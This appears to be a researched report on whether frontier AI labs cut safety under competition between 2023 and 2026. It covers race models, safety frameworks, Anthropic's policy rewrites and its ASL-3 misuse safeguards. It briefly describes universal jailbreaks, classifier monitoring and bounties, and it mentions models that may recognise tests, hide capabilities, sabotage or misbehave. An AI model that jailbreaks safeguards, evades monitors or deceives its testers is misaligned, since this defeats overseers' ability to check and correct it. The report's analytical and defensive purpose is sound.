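# Safety measures frontier AI companies adopted despite competition, 2023–2026

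## The race-to-the-bottom thesis and what would count against it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and each gains from releasing a stronger model before the others. The race-to-the-bottom thesis is that this competition makes them spend less on safety than each would without rivals. Yet between 2023 and 2026 these companies added many safety measures, some of them expensive.

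A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it applies when it finds them. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Companies guard against jailbreaks with misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Much of the drawback of classifiers comes from false positives, where they block something harmless, such as a student's chemistry question. Red-teaming means testing safeguards by having people or programs try to defeat them.

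Competition grew a great deal over the period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Anthropic launched its chatbot, Claude. By 2025 the companies were bidding for individual researchers. Meta hired one person away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million, according to Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. According to a June 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly considering drastic price cuts to reduce Anthropic's lead among corporate customers, while both companies prepared to go public. That September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg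 and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known formal version of the thesis. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

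A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1, since it has nobody to beat. Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has *c* = 0.7, team B has *c* = 0.5, and enmity is 0.5.

| Stage | A's safety | B's safety | A's score | B's score | Winner | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.50 | A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
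| B cuts | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.30 | −0.29 | B | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| A answers | 0.98 | 0.79 | −0.28 | −0.29 | A | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Cutting stops | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A (leader takes ties) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If both teams stay fully safe, B loses because it is behind, and it gets 0.5. If B cuts its safety to 0.79, it takes the lead with a 21 percent risk of disaster, but a 79 percent chance of a success worth 1 is better than a certain 0.5. A then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, B cuts again, and the cycle continues. To overtake A at any point, B must set its safety just below A's safety level minus the capability gap of 0.2, and B's expected payoff equals its own safety level. If B gives up, it gets half of A's safety level. The two payoffs are equal when A's safety is 0.4, so B stops cutting there. In general, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity,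 up to a maximum of 1.

A still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 60 percent. The risk rises this much mostly because B is so close to A. If the gap had been 0.5 or more, A could have kept every precaution and still won. With μ = 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average disaster probability, over all the gaps that chance might produce, of about 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five.

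They also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know about capabilities. If neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own, two teams with these numbers would both stay fully safe. This would be an argument against publishing test results, but it depends on each team choosing one safety level for the whole race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment and respond to each other. Secrecy then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

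The 2013 model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, added them in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They stated the thesis in the form used here, that companies may invest less in responsible development "than they would in the absence of competition". They argued that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. They conceded that the argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, which not every market offers.

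So it matters which harm a measure is meant to prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many ordinary kinds of accident but to neglect research into rare catastrophes. A company loses a customer when its model deletes that customer's files, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen may not hurt the company commercially until it causes enormous and widespread harm.

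In more recent models, the race to the bottom happens only under some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk restraint is the only equilibrium, even without government involvement. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are less hopeful about crowded markets, because in their model splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed.

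Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify how much faster labs move when they race than when they follow a common rule. Three racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The 18 months is an assumption, so only the 69 is a result, and it depends on a scenario in which full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power while the race continues cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 54 percent, while slowing down together cuts it to about 4 percent. If these estimates are roughly right, companies could add a lot of safety work and still leave most of the danger in place.

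### A race in the laboratory

Models show what perfectly calculating players would do, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what 338 people recruited online did, across 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game ran for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the task, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

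The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The strongest pattern the researchers found afterward was imitation. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

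That last result is weak support for the paper's title. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of position is slightly in the opposite direction.

The game makes the race-to-the-bottom mechanism more believable, since people with no stake in AI started copying each other's risky moves within a few rounds. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company with lawyers, large customers and staff who may resign. The game also built in the temptation, because Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the rival did. Setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the victims of a biological attack would mostly have no connection to the company whose model helped. The biggest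 limitation here is that every participant had a rival, so with no one playing alone for comparison, the experiment could not measure how much competition reduces safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether race models and experiments apply to real AI development depends on the conditions they represent, and that competition does not always reduce safety.

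### What the thesis predicts

In the race model's worked example, the leader still keeps 40 percent of full safety with a rival right behind it. The model therefore doesn't imply that no company will ever add a safety measure while its rivals are close. People who invoke a race to the bottom sometimes seem to mean this, but one expensive voluntary measure is enough to refute it.

The thesis itself, that companies add less protection than they would without rivals, is much harder to test, because nobody can observe OpenAI or Anthropic in a world where the other does not exist. A growing list of measures does not settle it either, since a lab could do twice as much about safety in 2026 as in 2023 and still be less safe. Models became far more capable over these years, so a company would have had to add protections with every release just to hold its risk steady.

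So the evidence has to be indirect. If the thesis is right, companies will shorten tests when a competitor is about to launch, make their promises conditional on what others do, and drop commitments that start to hurt them. The cuts should be worst where the leading companies are most closely matched. In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development, which is the kind of event the thesis predicts. The companies saw the danger themselves. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first.

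A safety measure would count against the thesis if it is expensive or slows the company down, if the company adopts it with a rival close behind and no law requiring it, and if the company keeps it once these drawbacks begin to show. It would count for more if competitors then copied the measure instead of undercutting it. Even this would not prove that competition puts no pressure on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it might mean only that the companies had come to fear a shared disaster enough to make restraint worthwhile.

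### Costly and cheap signals

A company can publish a promise to keep its safeguards even if it plans to drop them next year. Political scientists have long studied this problem between states, and *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied their work to AI. A published promise is cheap talk if the company loses nothing by making it, so it reveals little about what the company intends. A costly signal is an action that shows commitment because an insincere company would lose too much by taking it.

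CSET describes four ways in which a signal can be costly, a scheme that the political scientist Kai Quek had worked out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021):

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will cost the sender something if it backs down. A lab that promises to withhold a model above a certain level of danger ties its hands to the extent that customers, staff or regulators would punish it for breaking the promise.
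- Sunk costs are paid at the start and are gone whatever happens next, like the price of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due over time. Running a classifier on every request is an example, since the computing bill arrives for as long as the model is on sale.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back by behaving as it said it would. A company that invests in making its models easier to interpret may recover the money later through more reliable products.

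Quek's experiments found that all four can make a signal more credible when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. *Decoding Intentions* judged that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did little to signal a commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. It gave more credit to Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released something comparable, and giving up revenue in the meantime.

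Spending money on safety does not prove good faith, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries, explains why. Looking restrained now benefits a state that plans to exploit its power later at least as much as it benefits a sincere one, so the insincere state is willing to pay the same sunk costs. The argument applies fairly well to companies, since a lab that expects to drop its safeguards one day still benefits from the trust of customers and officials until then. Penalties for backing out are better evidence, but only while somebody is willing and able to impose them. Patell and Guest also warn that the people in charge may change their minds or be replaced, and that the gains from backing out may come to exceed the penalty. For example, a loss of reputation that would have frightened a lab in 2023 may look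 small next to its revenue in 2026.

### Five questions for each measure

A costly measure can also serve as a signal without improving safety, and a measure that costs almost nothing can prevent a great deal of harm. Judging the measures of 2023 to 2026 therefore requires looking at their effects on safety as well as their cost.

1. What does it cost? This includes computing power, staff and delay, and also the customers who leave after one false positive too many. A measure that costs nothing tells us little about the thesis, since even a company in a desperate race would adopt it.
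2. Can outsiders check it? Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a classifier. Hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, are safe from theft.
3. How easily can the company reverse it? Some measures disappear with an edit to a web page. Others involve contracts or hardware, or a public promise that people will remember.
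4. Does it reduce risk? The best evidence is a test by somebody who tried hard to defeat the measure and had no stake in the result. Much of the time the only evidence is the company's own.
5. Would law or profit have produced it anyway? If a statute requires a measure, or large customers insist on it, its adoption says little about what a company would give up for safety. It can still count against the expectation that competition drives standards down, since customers who demand safety are part of the competition too.

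## Published safety frameworks and how far they bind

A safety framework is easy to publish but becomes hard to follow if the company has promised to wait for protections and a model turns out to be dangerous before they are ready. Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Like most later frameworks, it took an if-then form: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going on.

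### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, has the steps in unusual detail. For weapons of mass destruction they ran as follows:

1. Anthropic names a threat, in this case that someone without special training uses the model to make a weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. A model reaches this one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. The comparison is with what the same people could have done with the internet of 2023, given funding and up to a year.
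3. It tests the model. Full tests fall due when a model has four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or after six months of smaller improvements. Testers use versions without safety training, because refusals would not stop a thief or a skilled jailbreaker.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the model is safely below the threshold. If they can't show that it is, they must treat it as above.
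5. Above the threshold, the model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the weights by attackers such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic expected the security part to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.
6. If ASL-3 isn't ready, Anthropic can use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on the subject or switching to a weaker model for it. If no stopgap is good enough, it must take the model out of use or, where the problem is theft, delete the weights. It also may not train an equally capable or stronger model until the security is in place.

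The rule about doubt in step 4 has mattered a great deal, because the tests often give no clear answer and Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. But the company's own executives make all of these judgments, including which threshold and tests to use and whether a stopgap is good enough. An outsider can check whether Anthropic published a report on time much more easily than whether its conclusions are correct.

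### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterward. The signatories promised to publish their own frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

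METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve signatories that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that six other signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In early 2026, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, also gave the total as twelve.

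Anthropic regards this spread as a success for what it calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes how he thinks this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. He also concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real". His account of recruits is plausible, but he is the person with the most reason to believe it. The frameworks also had other causes, since governments convened the Seoul summit and METR was promoting the idea to everyone.

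The count of twelve also makes the industry look better than it is. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, so it barely addresses the catastrophes that the Seoul signatories had in mind.

### What five companies promised

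The table compares five frameworks as of December 2025, using the excerpts and tallies that METR collected. In Google DeepMind's row, "misalignment" means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

| Company | Dangers covered | How it judges help with biological weapons | Has conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, automated AI research; cyberattacks under study | Significant help to people with basic technical training, compared with 2023 resources | Release and development |
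| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research, misalignment | Additional severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Release and development |
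| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Mainly scores on benchmarks | Release only |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. xAI relies on numerical thresholds, which make its promises easier to check but can be very lenient. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could release a model as long as the model lied less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures models to be dishonest.

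As the third column shows, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared their models with a fixed point in the past or with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release could not make their own models look safer. Meta asked whether its model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor has released something equally dangerous, Meta's model is no longer unique, and it seems the company could then release it without a special exception.

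Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each qualified their commitments according to what other developers did. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar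 ones.

Each clause is reasonable for a single company. If one chatbot already provides a pathogen recipe, refusing to provide it from another achieves little. But when several companies have such a clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the rest, much like the race to the bottom in the models. The main limit on the clauses is the requirement to announce a reduction publicly, which only works if the announcement would embarrass the company.

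### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

Through version 2.2, Anthropic described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which omits that sentence and lists protections in two columns. The first column covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

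The two columns are similar for AI that can help with known biological and chemical weapons, because Anthropic promised to keep ASL-3 protections or stronger ones. They differ widely for AI that can automate AI research. The industry column calls for developers to make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", could cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. In its own column, Anthropic promised ambitious security research, better red-teaming, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behavior.

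In place of the pause commitment, version 3.0 introduced four things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but says it will grade itself on them openly.
- Risk Reports come out every three to six months and give the company's view of the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, must both approve the report.
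- External review of a Risk Report becomes compulsory when the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and when Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.
- Commitments about competitors apply in three situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match them and delay until it does. If one competitor has a clearly better protection that would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

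The company's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is the strongest of these, but it does not apply when the leading companies are closely matched, which is when the race model predicts the worst cuts to safety.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a single company cannot make AI safe by stopping. If it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thus gave the race-to-the-bottom thesis as its reason for weakening a promise. It added that the situation "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. So no rival had yet forced the change, and the old footnote would already have let Anthropic respond if one had.

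Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were out before such trials ended. Federal policy in the United States had moved toward competitiveness. Anthropic also said it might later need some protections that no company could provide alone. The think tank RAND's highest security level for model weights, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND has judged it "currently not possible".

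According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. Under the old policy, if the company admitted that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or even pause, so it had an incentive not to admit it.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and the history of the escape clause supports them. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Readers who took that version to be nearly unconditional were right. The second version broadened the clause to cover any competitor without equivalent protections.

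Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the change but ended with a more positive one. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regretted losing the alarm that a pause would have raised, since a report admitting that the danger was too high but justifying the release anyway would not cause as much. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier lab was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their proposed improvements would demand fairly little of the company, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They worried that other companies would copy the weakening but not the new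 reports.

Their point about honesty is good, but it doesn't cover everything Anthropic removed. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement to write the case. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models, and the Risk Reports continue that work. Still, the timing is awkward for Anthropic's argument that it had to drop only distant, impossible commitments.

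### The threshold Anthropic reached nine months later

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to substitute for scarce world-class experts, whereas before it only had to "significantly help". But the weapon now only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19, instead of far worse.

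Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also cross it, if automation plausibly caused much of the speedup and the trend looked likely to accelerate further. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold is a year equivalent to about an 81-fold increase.

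Under the new wording, AI could do a huge share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as something else, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might continue to cancel out. The same revision reduced the required readership of a fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of July 15, a week after that revision. Its part on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It also has a section on ways the analysis could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company thinks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but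 thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

Five days after METR's review came out, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

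The declaration shows how the rewrite loosened Anthropic's obligations. For a very similar threshold, version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic had never spelled out the details of ASL-4, but it had promised to define them before training or deploying a model that needed it. Under version 3.4, it must carry out the security research, record-keeping and tests and produce the externally reviewed reports, but it can keep training. The company did make the admission, as Karnofsky's argument about incentives would predict. One case doesn't prove him right, since anyone selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose such things.

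On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier in the fall, after a series of incidents of model misbehavior, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were slowing down some training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). These slowdowns were a greater sacrifice than publishing a framework, and they happened in the same year that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The threat of falling behind evidently does not rule out restraint. But Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes, and the pause covers only general release, while the old commitment also covered training. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which contains no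 general duty to pause, as its current policy.

### How well companies have kept their promises

The broadest test of voluntary promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. These covered matters such as testing before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against its own detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies got zero.

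A zero here means that a company has published nothing that would earn it credit. The company may still protect its weights, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The low scores are better evidence that the public cannot check the promise than that companies broke it.

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI rated twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified a capability level at which it would pause development. The ratings cover only the documents, so a company with careful practices but a vague framework would score badly. They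 also predate version 3.0.

Anthropic has the best-documented record, partly because it publishes its own lapses. The October 2024 entry in its policy history lists several (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems fair for a delay of three days. But it also changed the rules it had failed to meet, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

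Two more changes came shortly before the rules would have applied. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For instance, it argued that a jailbreak would give far more people access to a dangerous model than theft by an employee would. Still, a promise that the company can rewrite as the deadline approaches binds it only weakly.

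Anthropic has done better on the newer, softer goals. By April 2026 it had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a harder goal almost three months early. The goal was to develop a way of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined findings of the outsiders it pays through bug bounties. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It graded the result itself, comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

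Companies still limit outside checks by restricting what reviewers can publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The simple race model leaves out this effect of competition, in which a company may be taking a precaution but can't let outsiders see the proof without helping its rivals. Cotra argues that a more basic problem is that companies do not yet make claims about risk in a form that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

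The American government still prefers voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, which calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* accurately describes the commitment's legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. The RSP sets more ambitious goals, but it is still a policy that Anthropic's board can change after consulting the trust.

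## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 protections in 2025

Anthropic's policy first required major new protections in May 2025, when the company was about to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections, though it had not established that it was. On May 22 the company announced that it was activating them (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025).

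### How Anthropic made the decision

Anthropic's threshold for requiring ASL-3 protections was a model's ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below that threshold to be released under ASL-2, the baseline level, at which Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and secures the weights against opportunistic thieves. However, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected a model in the near future to approach or cross the threshold. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready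 before it had to use them, and it expected the first version to need a lot of fixing.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and it behaved more worryingly when experts questioned it. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

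By the time Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it had little choice, because releasing the model under ASL-2 would have broken the rule about doubtful cases in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic nevertheless presented the protections as a precaution that its policy allowed, and said it might remove them if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

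Starting early made the rule much easier to follow. If Anthropic had begun building the protections only after testing Opus 4, it would have had to hold the model back or rely on stopgaps while its rivals released theirs. Still, the evidence was ambiguous enough that a company determined to avoid the protections could have argued that the model was below the threshold, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

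### Protections against misuse

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its CBRN abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as finding the most likely ways that AI could help individuals get a CBRN weapon and putting significant obstacles in their way. The company rejected a stricter reading that would require it to block even very unlikely routes or block the likely ones perfectly, because it thought the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also said that nobody could yet put a well-founded number on the risk.

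After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic designed the protections on the assumption that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, since the work takes a lot of knowledge and often goes wrong. They could get that much help only with a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in the field, and only if it left the quality of the answers mostly intact. Anthropic did not set out to block single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, because one fact would not get an amateur far.

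The main barrier is a set of misuse classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic added five more layers around them:

- Offline monitoring means that other classifiers check conversations afterward. They can be more powerful than the live ones because no customer is waiting, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks and to estimate how often the live classifiers make mistakes.
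- A bug bounty pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. The more questions the jailbreak works on and the better the answers, the higher the payment. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to find a top-quality one, the reward comes to $520 an hour.
- Threat intelligence firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. They also look for leaked API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, especially keys from customers with exemptions.
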